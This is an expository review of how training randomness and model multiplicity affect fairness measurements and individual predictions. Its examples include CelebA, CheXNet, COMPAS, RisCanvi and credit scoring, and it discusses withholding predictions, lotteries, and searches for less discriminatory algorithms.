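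Batches with many high-earning women probably push women's scores up, so more women pass the cut-off. This helps those who earn more than $50,000 but also creates more false positives among the rest. Ganesh and colleagues point out that somebody could use the same technique to make a model less fair on purpose. Inspecting the training data would not reveal it, because the data are unchanged.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

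Setting every seed does not make training fully repeatable. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested 27 ways of training image classifiers, 22 of them designed to reduce bias. They ran each one 16 times with the same seed, starting weights and data order, and scored the resulting 432 models on seven measures of bias.

The largest spread in an overall score, among 189 combinations of technique and measure, was 12.6 points. The gap in selection rates between men and women there ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For one standard classifier, the same measure, averaged over many labels, varied by less than 0.1 points.

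The 12.6-point spread came from a technique that tries to reduce bias in CelebA by adding a penalty to the training objective. The gap in true positive rates varied over a range of 7.2 points among models trained with this penalty, compared with 2.1 points among models trained without it. Reducing bias can thus make the remaining bias less predictable. In 36 of the 103 comparisons where a technique lowered the average bias, it also increased the variance.

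Variation of this size can change the conclusion of a fairness evaluation. Two identical runs of one classifier scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact, on either side of a 20% limit that a US legal case had used. Another technique scored better than the standard classifier in a favourable pair of runs (6.1% against 7.8% on a measure of how far a model exaggerates bias), but worse on average over 16 runs (8.7% against 7.4%). Qian and colleagues found 32 papers on fairness in deep learning at leading conferences between 2016 and 2020, and only 11 of them used repeated runs.

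The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors, the chips on which most networks train, split a sum into parts, calculate the parts in parallel and combine the results in an order that can differ from run to run.

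Training amplifies these tiny differences. Jordan slightly altered one starting weight, and after 128 epochs the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of only the first training step had a similar effect.

Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, always add numbers in the same order. On graphics processors, special software settings can enforce a fixed order, but Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that this increased training time by as much as 746%. Qian and colleagues found that the settings available in 2021 did not remove all the variation in fairness.

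### Choosing the run with the best overall score

Developers who train several networks usually keep the one with the best overall score. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) examined what this choice leaves undetermined in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*. They trained CheXNet, a network that detects 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, 50 times with the same starting weights, changing only the order of the images.

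Overall performance hardly changed across runs. For any one abnormality, the best and worst runs differed in AUC by at most 0.023. However, the gap between men and women in true positive rates varied by as much as 22.6 points across runs for a single abnormality. In the most extreme run, the gap reached 28.9 points. A higher true positive rate means fewer missed diagnoses, so if a hospital chose among these networks by AUC, chance would largely determine how much more often the network missed diagnoses in one sex than in the other.

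Forde and colleagues argue that choosing a measure means judging which errors matter. In one of their examples, one cancer detector is right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and another is right for 90% of women and 92% of men. The first has the higher overall accuracy. If the disease is breast cancer, which is much more common in women, the second may be the better choice, provided its extra point of accuracy for women means fewer missed cancers. Forde and colleagues do not show that the run with the best AUC tends to have a larger gap.

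### Three sources of chance

Much of this variation may be noise. A measured fairness gap depends on three kinds of chance, and retraining with new seeds varies only one of them.

| Source of chance | What would differ in a repetition | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | The people in the test set | Testing more people, especially from small groups |
| Training sample | The people in the training set | Collecting more training data |
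| Seed | Starting weights, data order and similar choices | Averaging over several runs |

The effect of the test sample is easy to calculate. The earlier example had 200 minority members, 800 majority members and a 10% error rate in both groups. The standard error of a rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.1 points for the minority and 1.1 for the majority. The standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 1.1²), or about 2.4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.6 points in each direction. A measured gap of 4 points would therefore be compatible with no gap in the population.

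Gaps in true positive rates are less precise because they use only the people who have the outcome. If a quarter of each group has the outcome and the model finds 80% of them, the minority's rate is estimated from 50 people. The standard error of the gap is then 6.3 points, and the 95% interval extends about 12 points each way. Halving these margins would take four times as many people.

These figures describe how much one finished model's gap would vary between samples of people. Models that differ only in their seeds are tested on the same people and give the same predictions for most of them, so their measured gaps vary less. The earlier estimate for the gap in error rates was 1.8 points, so a standard deviation of 1.8 points across ten seeds would be no evidence that any of the ten models is fairer than another.

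Rearranging Jordan's identity for the variance across seeds removes this noise. For a group with n members in the test set,

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance across seeds − average variance per person / n).

The variance per person is q(1 − q), where q is the share of runs that are wrong about that person. Suppose a group of 200 people has an observed standard deviation of 2 points across seeds and an average variance per person of 0.05. The observed variance is 0.0004 and the noise is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This leaves a true variance of about 0.00015, or a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Anyone who has trained the models can do this calculation by recording each model's prediction for each person.

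The effect of the training sample is harder to assess. Ganesh and colleagues kept the same training data in every run, as did Qian and colleagues, so their results leave out this source of variation. A fairness gap may therefore be less certain than the variation across seeds suggests, even with many seeds. Repeating the random split of the data would add some of the missing variation, but it would change the training and test samples together.

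### How the experiments stand up to the objection

The chest X-ray result is the most open to doubt. Forde and colleagues included abnormalities with as few as about 50 test examples for each sex. Fifty draws from a normal distribution span about 4.5 standard deviations, so a range of 22.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. With 50 positive examples for each sex, noise alone could produce that much variation if each image independently had a one-in-fifteen chance in any run of getting a prediction that differed from its usual one. They also set a new cut-off for each network, which moves true positive rates even when the ranking of patients barely changes.

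Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy in CelebA varied more between runs for men and older people than for women and younger people. They attribute this to a scarcity of positive examples. The training data contain 1,387 for men and 22,880 for women. If positive examples of men are as scarce in the test data, the measurements for men would also be noisier, so one cannot tell from this comparison alone how much of the extra variation is real.

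Noise cannot explain the largest result from Qian and colleagues. The standard CelebA test set has nearly 20,000 images. Even if each sex had only 5,000 images and every prediction were a coin toss, the gap in selection rates would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, compared with the 2.9 points observed.

Ganesh and colleagues chose orders of the training data by their effect on the fairness gap in the validation set, and the same orders had the expected effect on a test set of about 39,000 different people. Amir and colleagues found little agreement between validation and test gaps in their hospital data, but the minority groups in that data were far smaller.

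### What "harmless and inevitable" covers

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) states the objection most forcefully. Its subtitle calls variance between runs "harmless and inevitable", and its abstract suggests that this variance is less of a practical problem than researchers had thought. The paper is the first version of the work that supplies the noise formula. Jordan published the 2024 version under a more neutral title.

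Variation in test accuracy between training runs is "inevitable" because of a property that trained networks approximately have. If about a third of the networks label certain images "cat", about a third of those images show cats. The networks must therefore disagree on these images, and any finite test set will favour some networks by luck. "Harmless" refers to the result that true accuracy hardly differs between runs of standard image classifiers.

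That result concerns average accuracy on data like the training data. It does not rule out real changes for subgroups, because one group's error rate can rise while another's falls and overall accuracy stays the same.

Jordan checked whether errors on different images tend to occur together. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by 2 percentage points or more. But a group's accuracy can vary noticeably without any strongly linked pairs. The variance of a group's true error rate equals the average covariance between the errors on its members. A standard deviation of 2 points requires an average covariance of only 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points, which is a fiftieth of the departure Jordan looked for. His check therefore does not settle whether subgroup accuracy is stable.

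Jordan's own results contradict the claim that variation between runs is "harmless" when the data are shifted. Besides the large variation on ImageNet-Sketch, he found a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 0.18 points on two other shifted collections, roughly five times the figure for ordinary ImageNet images. Seeds that did well on one collection were hardly any better on most of the others. The clearest exception was a pair of collections that both contain many sketches. No seed was generally robust, so a run that works well for one unfamiliar population may be no better for another.

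Unstable training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. After he removed the noise, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Training the larger model several times and keeping the best run therefore brings a real improvement.

### Twenty seeds with almost no effect

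Sometimes the seed hardly matters because it controls very little. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early-warning systems, which colleges use to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Colleges often buy these systems and cannot change the model inside, so the researchers trained their own model on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, treated it as locked, and tested six ways of adjusting its predictions to make them fairer.

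One of the six methods trains a second, simpler model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and then replaces predictions that appear biased. When this method was run with 20 seeds, the results for gender and residency were identical every time. For age, the only change was in the smallest group, 778 students of unknown age, where the false positive rate varied by half a percentage point.

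The seed affected only the training of the second model, a logistic regression. Like the regressions behind the genetic scores, it normally has a single best solution. Jordan saw the same stability with a linear image classifier, whose accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. The method then replaced few predictions: none for gender, 706 of 42,138 for residency, and 86 or 87 for age. It also chose which group to favour by group size, which is the same in every run. The locked model, a large collection of decision trees, was never retrained, so the 20 seeds provide no information about what would happen if a vendor retrained it.

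The result was stable but unfair. For residency, the method favoured international students because they were the smaller group, even though the locked model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. With every seed, the share of struggling international students whom the system failed to flag rose from 56% to 77%.

The results were stable but still imprecise. The test data included 42 students whose gender was unknown or neither male nor female. Of these, 24 did not complete their programmes, and the system failed to flag 7 of them, or 29%. This rate was the same for all 20 seeds, but its 95% interval, which reflects only the choice of test students, ran from 12% to 48%.

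## Recidivism prediction: equal accuracy, different people flagged

A fairness gap compares group averages. It can stay the same when a model's errors move from one member of a group to another, even though the change matters a great deal to both people. In recidivism prediction, a model estimates whether someone who has committed a crime will commit another. Courts and prisons may consult the estimate when they decide on bail, parole or prison conditions, so a person can lose their freedom because of an error.

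### Equal gaps, different people

In this invented example, three models predict which of ten released prisoners will reoffend. "Flag" means that the model predicts the person will.

| Person | Group | Reoffended | Baseline | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| 2 | X | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| 3 | X | no | flag | – | – |
| 4 | X | no | – | flag | – |
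| 5 | X | no | – | – | flag |
| 6 | Y | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| 7 | Y | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| 8 | Y | no | flag | – | flag |
| 9 | Y | no | – | flag | – |
| 10 | Y | no | – | – | – |

All three models are 80% accurate. Each wrongly flags one person in each group and makes no other errors, so the groups have the same error rate (20%), false positive rate (one in three) and false negative rate (zero). An evaluation based only on accuracy and fairness gaps can't distinguish the models, but only the baseline flags person 3, and only model 2 flags person 4.

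Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of this kind of disagreement. Both compare a baseline, usually the most accurate model, with every other model in the set of good models. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one of those models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single other model. For n people, a baseline h₀ and competing models h,

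ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions for person i differ and 0 if they agree.

Suppose the three models in the table make up the whole set. Persons 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 each get a different prediction from model 2 or model 3 than from the baseline, so the ambiguity is 50%. Switching from the baseline to model 2 changes four predictions, and switching to model 3 changes two, so the discrepancy is 40%.

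Accuracy limits the discrepancy. With only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The discrepancy therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. The example reaches this limit, at 2 × 20% + 0 = 40%.

Ambiguity can go higher because it combines the disagreements of many models. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can reach 100% even if every model is equally accurate for both groups. For example, suppose there are two groups of five people and five models, each with a 20% error rate in both groups. If each model errs on a different person in each group, all ten people get conflicting predictions.

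### How many predictions could change

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight US datasets about rearrest or failure to appear in court. The best-known dataset comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 published records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Researchers train their own models on these records, so their results do not describe COMPAS itself.

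The models were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and flag anyone whose total passes a cut-off. To find the discrepancy, Marx and colleagues searched for the classifier that disagreed with the baseline as often as possible while staying within the error tolerance. To find the ambiguity, they searched, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction, and counted the person as ambiguous if that classifier's error was within the tolerance.

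On the COMPAS rearrest data, the baseline was wrong about 33.4% of people in the test set. Switching to another model with an error rate at most one percentage point higher could change the predictions for up to 17% of people (the discrepancy). In total, 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one such model (the ambiguity). Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

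The classifier behind the 17% discrepancy had a test error of 34.5%, 1.1 percentage points higher than the baseline's. The two classifiers disagreed on 15.1% of the about 1,076 people in the test set. The difference in error therefore has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a developer could not tell from this test which classifier was really more accurate.

The search behind the 44% ambiguity built a model specifically to reverse each prediction, so the figure does not show that ordinary retraining would change the prediction for 44% of people. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different training settings, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They warn that this simpler method can detect predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out. As in the hiring example with two weights, the set of good models contains many that a normal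 pipeline would never return.

Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measures to models that return a risk score, and for rearrest it reports ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. Which group has the highest ambiguity evidently depends on the outcome and on how researchers measure ambiguity.

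A developer could try to choose between the models with a fairness test. Among the models within the one-point tolerance, Marx and colleagues looked for those with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

### Self-consistency

Ambiguity does not distinguish between a person whose prediction only one unusual model would reverse and a person on whom the models are evenly split. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases with a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different samples of data give a person the same prediction.

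They estimate it with a bootstrap that resamples the training records 101 times, and train one model on each sample. If B₁ of the B models flag a person and B₀ do not,

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1)).

If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If they split 81 to 20, it is 0.68, and if they split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, about what coin tosses would give. The measure does not use the true outcome, so a prediction can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong.

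This method varies the training sample instead of the random seed. Cooper and colleagues used it to train 101 random forests on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly. The distribution of self-consistency was almost the same for white and non-white people.

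The type of model probably explains part of this instability. The random forests correctly classified roughly 95% of their training examples, compared with just over 70% for logistic regression, yet the two did about equally well on test data. A model that fits its training data so closely also fits the quirks of that sample, which change with every new draw.

### Withholding arbitrary predictions

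Cooper and colleagues propose withholding any prediction whose self-consistency is below a chosen threshold and giving everyone else the majority prediction. They use a threshold of 0.75 in their examples, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. In a second version, each of the 101 predictions is itself the majority vote of a group of models. Voting makes the predictions steadier, so fewer people fall below the threshold.

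They report that almost all the standard datasets they tested were close to fair once they accounted for arbitrariness, without using any method designed to reduce bias, but their most detailed examples support a narrower claim.

| Data, model and gap | Average single model | Withholding | Voting, then withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forests: false negatives, men and women | 6.3 points | 4.1 | 5.8 |
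| New York mortgages, random forests: false negatives, Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression: false positives, white and non-white people | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Simple withholding reduced the gap in the income data but widened it slightly in the mortgage and COMPAS data. In those two datasets, the average model already had a small gap, but error rates varied between individual models, so a researcher who trained only a few could easily have reported a much larger gap. The results are therefore stronger evidence against judging fairness from a few models than for using withholding to close gaps. Grouping all non-white people together may also hide larger differences between smaller groups.

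Withholding predictions lowered the error rates of both groups in all three cases, partly because it excludes the people who are hardest to predict. In the income data, the error rate was 8% for the people who still got a prediction and close to 40% for those who did not. People who get no prediction still need a decision, and with random forests and a threshold of 0.75, they would make up almost half of the people in the COMPAS data.

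Cooper and colleagues would leave these cases to some other process, such as human judgement. The agency then has to pay for the extra reviews, and the people concerned may wait longer. They may also face an official who is no more accurate or consistent than the model. The model's fairness gap will not show whether that official treats groups differently. Withholding can also affect one group more than another. In the income data, simple withholding left out a larger share of men than of women. Cooper and colleagues consider this better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions, and they report that large differences of this kind were rare.

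Lockfisch and colleagues similarly propose that doctors review the medical images on which their 50 classifiers disagreed. This removes all measurable disagreement from the remaining predictions, but the researchers did not study how it would affect doctors' decisions or patients' health.

### A risk tool in Catalan prisons

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined the problem in RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess inmates. RisCanvi combines 43 features, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education or drug use.

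The data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Singh and Castillo counted someone as a recidivist only if the person returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. A return alone was not enough, because slow courts sometimes imprison people for crimes that predate their first sentence. They did not use rearrest as the outcome because police arrest some groups more readily than others. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that labelled every release. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom were recidivists.

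Their models are scoring systems that give each feature a whole number of points and flag anyone whose total passes a cut-off. The points can't be negative, so progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. The search starts with a program called SLIM, which looks for the most accurate scoring system. FairSLIM then looks for models whose error is within a tolerance of that system's, and minimises the largest gap in false positive or false negative rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Neither program ran long enough to prove that its solution was the best. Singh and Castillo ran the search with ten seeds and, at a tolerance of one point, kept 78 models with similarly small gaps in the training data.

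The last row of the table below combines these 78 models by giving each person the lowest of their 78 risk scores. CatBoost is a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy among recidivists and accuracy among everyone else.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, test | False positive rate, test | False negative rate, test | False positive gap, training / test | False negative gap, training / test |
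|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 4.9 / 7.5 | 14.5 / 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 17.8 / 11.4 | 11.5 / 5.4 |
| SLIM | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 30.1 / 2.5 | 15.7 / 5.9 |
| Lowest of 78 FairSLIM scores | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 14.2 / 0.5 | 8.9 / 5.9 |

Singh and Castillo report that FairSLIM reduced the largest gap on the test set to 5 points or less. But SLIM's gaps were already small there, averaging 2.5 and 5.9 points over ten seeds, and the 5.9 had a standard deviation of 3.2. The search clearly reduced the gaps in the training data, but among people released in 2019, the improvement over SLIM is well within the variation between seeds.

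The 78 models assigned considerably different points to each feature, but their predictions were mostly the same. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the test set, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. For the remaining people, roughly 570 of 1,881, the prediction depended on the choice of model. Most of them had scores close to the cut-off.

Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo prove that agreement among a large pool of models with an average error rate e cannot fall below approximately 1 − 2e(1 − e). For SLIM, e was about 35% on the test set, so the limit is about 54%. The models agreed far more often than this because they tended to make mistakes about the same people.

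The 91% applies only to the models this search found. Marx and colleagues found over four times as much ambiguity with a targeted search as with ordinary variation in training settings. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not check whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given person's prediction.

### Whether a smaller gap means more arbitrary predictions

Singh and Castillo suggest that their fairness and rehabilitation requirements may have increased agreement by excluding many models. They did not compare pools of models with and without the requirements, so their results do not show whether reducing the gap made predictions more or less arbitrary.

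Long and colleagues made such a comparison and found that reducing the gap can make predictions much more arbitrary. They trained ten models with different seeds, applied established methods for reducing bias to each, and measured how much each person's score varied between models. In data on US high-school students, the original random forests mostly agreed. After one of these methods, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but 20% got predictions close to a coin toss. On Brazilian exam data, the average gap in true and false positive rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made scores more consistent for the steadier half of the students and much less consistent for the other half.

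An extra requirement can replace one best model with several. Suppose that a cut-off of 50 on a risk score makes the fewest errors but produces a gap of 15 points, and the developer wants a gap of at most 10. Cut-offs of 45 and 55 might both meet that limit with the same number of errors. The developer's choice between them then determines the prediction for everyone who scores between 45 and 55.

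The increase is not inevitable. A third method produced models that gave the same prediction for about 90% of the Brazilian students. In the US data, models with a strict fairness limit were no more arbitrary than those with a loose one, although both were more arbitrary than the original models. The choice of method seems to matter more than the size of the reduction. The two studies may give such different impressions because Singh and Castillo built fairness into the search for a scoring system, whereas Long and colleagues mostly adjusted existing models.

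### Whether the decision changes too

An arbitrary prediction affects a person only if someone acts on it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data. The models put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers then chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

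Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the score shown hardly affected the officers' decisions. However, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chances.

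The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score led to automatic rejection. Courts may rely on scores more heavily. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors in Catalonia have opposed parole by quoting a high RisCanvi score that prison staff had already lowered.

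### Whether an arbitrary prediction wrongs the person

Suppose an official denies parole to person 3 because the baseline flagged him. Person 3 can point out that model 2 is just as accurate, treats the groups just as equally and did not flag him. The official can defend using a model of this quality, but the same defence applies to model 2. If a random seed decided between them, the reason for using the baseline rather than model 2 has nothing to do with person 3 or with public safety. Cooper and colleagues argue on these grounds that when models from one procedure split evenly on whether to flag a person, the procedure's predictions are too uncertain to justify either outcome. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) considers such arbitrariness a matter for regulators and suggests that auditors could measure it.

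One reply is that every cut-off is partly arbitrary. If a court flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a person at 51% is flagged and a person at 49% is not, although the evidence about them is almost the same. This happens even with a perfectly repeatable model, and we can't tell from the data alone that 50% is a better cut-off than 52%. Singh and Castillo's finding that models disagree mainly near the cut-off strengthens this reply, because those are the people whose flags would change anyway if the cut-off moved slightly.

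But a court can announce a cut-off, apply it to everyone and defend it as a balance between two kinds of error, and a defendant can argue that it is too low. Nobody can give a reason for preferring one seed to another, and the defendant usually does not know there was a choice. The reply is also weaker when the disagreement falls mainly on one group, as it did in the COMPAS data on violent crime.

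A more radical reply, which Lockfisch and colleagues cite from the philosophical literature, is that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs a person only if they have some other right that requires reasons. A lender with a poor method for selecting borrowers may lose money, but it is hard to see why applicants should have a right to the lender's efficiency. If the lender rejects people because of their race, the wrong is discrimination, not arbitrariness. On this view, arbitrary exclusion still becomes a serious problem when many employers use one vendor's model and the same person loses every opportunity.

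The argument is more convincing for private lenders than for prisons. A state that detains someone normally owes that person a reason. Spanish law requires a judgement of how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and Singh and Castillo argue that any remaining doubt should benefit the inmate.

### Averaging, lotteries and the benefit of the doubt

Developers can make predictions less dependent on one training run by averaging many models. Long and colleagues prove that the chance that two such averages differ by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of models. After bias reduction, averages of 17 models on the US data and 30 on the Brazilian data varied no more than single models did before bias reduction. The fairness gaps stayed small, though Long and colleagues can't guarantee this in general.

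Cooper and colleagues object that a repeatable result can still be arbitrary. If 51 of 101 models flag someone, two more models could reverse the majority. Even if a huge number of models always produced a 51% majority, that would be a weak reason to keep a person in prison. Averaging also makes a score harder to explain to staff and inmates who need to understand it.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) recommends more randomness when there are too few places for everyone who deserves one. It relies on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness gives people claims of different strengths. Someone with a stronger claim should have a better chance, but a slightly weaker claim should not reduce a person's chance to zero. A weighted lottery meets both conditions. If three people have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on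 a single place, they get chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Always choosing the person with the highest score would give the other two no chance, even if the scores were wrong.

A hidden seed doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody sets the odds according to people's claims. Jain and colleagues also argue for lotteries because predictions are uncertain, and a fixed ranking repeats the same mistakes about the same people. Their argument suits scarce goods such as job interviews, organs or places in a rehabilitation programme. It applies less easily to a risk flag, because there is no fixed number of low-risk labels to share out. Singh and Castillo add that the people involved often dislike randomised decisions.

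Marx and colleagues suggest that agencies could give people with conflicting predictions the more favourable one, or decide not to use a model. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule follows the first suggestion. It had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods they compared, which included averaging and picking a model at random. Compared with SLIM, the rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019 and missed about 77 more recidivists. This would benefit inmates but harm the victims of any additional crimes.

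Some of the gain may come from correcting models that overpredicted recidivism. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only known recidivists, because five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, about 55% of the training examples were recidivists, compared with 29% of the test set. The rule's results also depend on the number of models, since adding one can lower a person's score but never raise it. An agency that adopted the rule would therefore have to justify which models it includes.

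## Searching equally accurate models for one with less disparity

Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same people. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see this as an opportunity, because a developer who can build many such models can pick one with smaller fairness gaps without giving up any accuracy. This contradicts the common view that improving fairness always reduces accuracy.

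Developers who keep the most accurate model they have trained may miss an equally accurate one with less disparity. Black and colleagues also argue that better accuracy can widen the choice of models. A more flexible model may fit the data better than a linear one, and its decision boundary has more bends that can shift when training changes. The breast ultrasound results of Lockfisch and colleagues suggest the opposite.

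Legal scholars use the term "less discriminatory algorithm" for a model that serves the same business purpose as another with less disparate impact. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to make a reasonable search for one before they use a model. How much a search can reduce disparity depends on how widely disparity varies among equally accurate models, and on whether a small disparity in the test data stays small for new applicants.

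### Retraining and optimisation

The simplest search is to retrain a model many times with new seeds or new random samples of the training data, discard any version that is not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest disparity between groups. The developer uses group membership only to compare the finished models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing different families of model first, such as decision trees and logistic regression. It presents this as a low-resource addition or alternative to tuning one family at length.

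Developers can use optimisation to search directly for a model with a small gap. Coston and colleagues set a limit on the error and minimise the gap, whereas most methods for fair training set a limit on the gap and minimise the error. A bank usually knows what default rate it can accept, but it may not know what gap it should tolerate. Maximising the gap under the same limit on error gives the upper end of the range of possible gaps. Suppose a bank's credit score has an approval gap of 14 points, and the models that are at least as accurate have gaps from 3 to 15 points. The bank could then remove most of the gap without losing accuracy.

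Their algorithm minimises

gap + λ × (error − error limit).

The method raises the weight λ when the error is above the limit and lowers it when the error is below, until it balances error against disparity. It produces a set of models, each with a probability, and the error limit applies to their weighted average. Coston and colleagues used this method to build a credit-scoring model with smaller disparities than the benchmark. They also audited COMPAS and found that its disparity between black and white defendants was larger than that of any model in the set of good models. This is possible because COMPAS does not belong to the class of models they searched.

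A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model that looks fair among past borrowers may treat the whole pool of applicants quite differently. Coston and colleagues use data on borrowers to estimate how likely it is that rejected applicants with similar features would have repaid. The estimate is valid only if the recorded features capture everything that both influenced past lending decisions and helps predict repayment. It could be wrong if, for example, loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews that helped predict repayment.

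### A deliberate search compared with luck

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a deliberate search can gain over a random choice. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions for N people, so there are 2^N possible models. They start from an ideal model that uses each person's true probability p of a good outcome and predicts "yes" if p is above 0.5. Reversing one prediction adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0.04 for someone with a 52% chance of repaying a loan but 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance.

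Reversing the most uncertain predictions therefore narrows a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 50 female applicants and approves a larger share of the men. Approving one more woman narrows the gap in approval rates by two percentage points. If reversing the decision for each of the ten women just below the cut-off adds 0.05 expected errors, approving all ten narrows the gap by 20 points and adds half an expected error, which lowers expected accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

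Dai and colleagues applied this method to three standard datasets. In German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, and in a set of health records, it removed the entire gap in positive predictions with an accuracy loss of less than half a point. In Adult, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, removing the gap required a loss of slightly more than two points.

For German Credit, the set of good models contains about 5 × 10^65 models at a tolerance of half a point and 6 × 10^119 at two points, both tiny fractions of the roughly 10^301 possible models. Most models in the set lie close to the error limit, so a company that picks one at random should expect to use up the whole tolerance. Logistic regressions that Dai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way used much less of it, from about 2% to 40% on average.

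Drawing models at random gave mixed results. For German Credit at a two-point tolerance, the fairest 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the starting model's. Dai and colleagues suggest that a company could achieve this reduction by taking the fairest of 40 models, but 40 draws have only a 64% chance of including one that good (1 − 0.975^40). In the health data, drawing from all possible models was not very effective, but drawing from logistic regressions worked better.

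These figures describe what is possible in principle. Most of the models are arbitrary lists of predictions that no training procedure would produce, and the probabilities treated as true are estimates from another model. The fairest solution also amounts to setting a lower cut-off for one group, and legal scholars disagree about whether a lender may use group membership in this way. The method also affects the two groups unequally. To remove the German Credit gap, it reversed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

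### When to stop retraining

A company that searches by retraining could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company pays to train each new model and has to decide when to accept the best one so far. If training one more model costs c and the company values each one-point reduction in the gap at b, then training another is worthwhile as long as the expected reduction is larger than c/b points.

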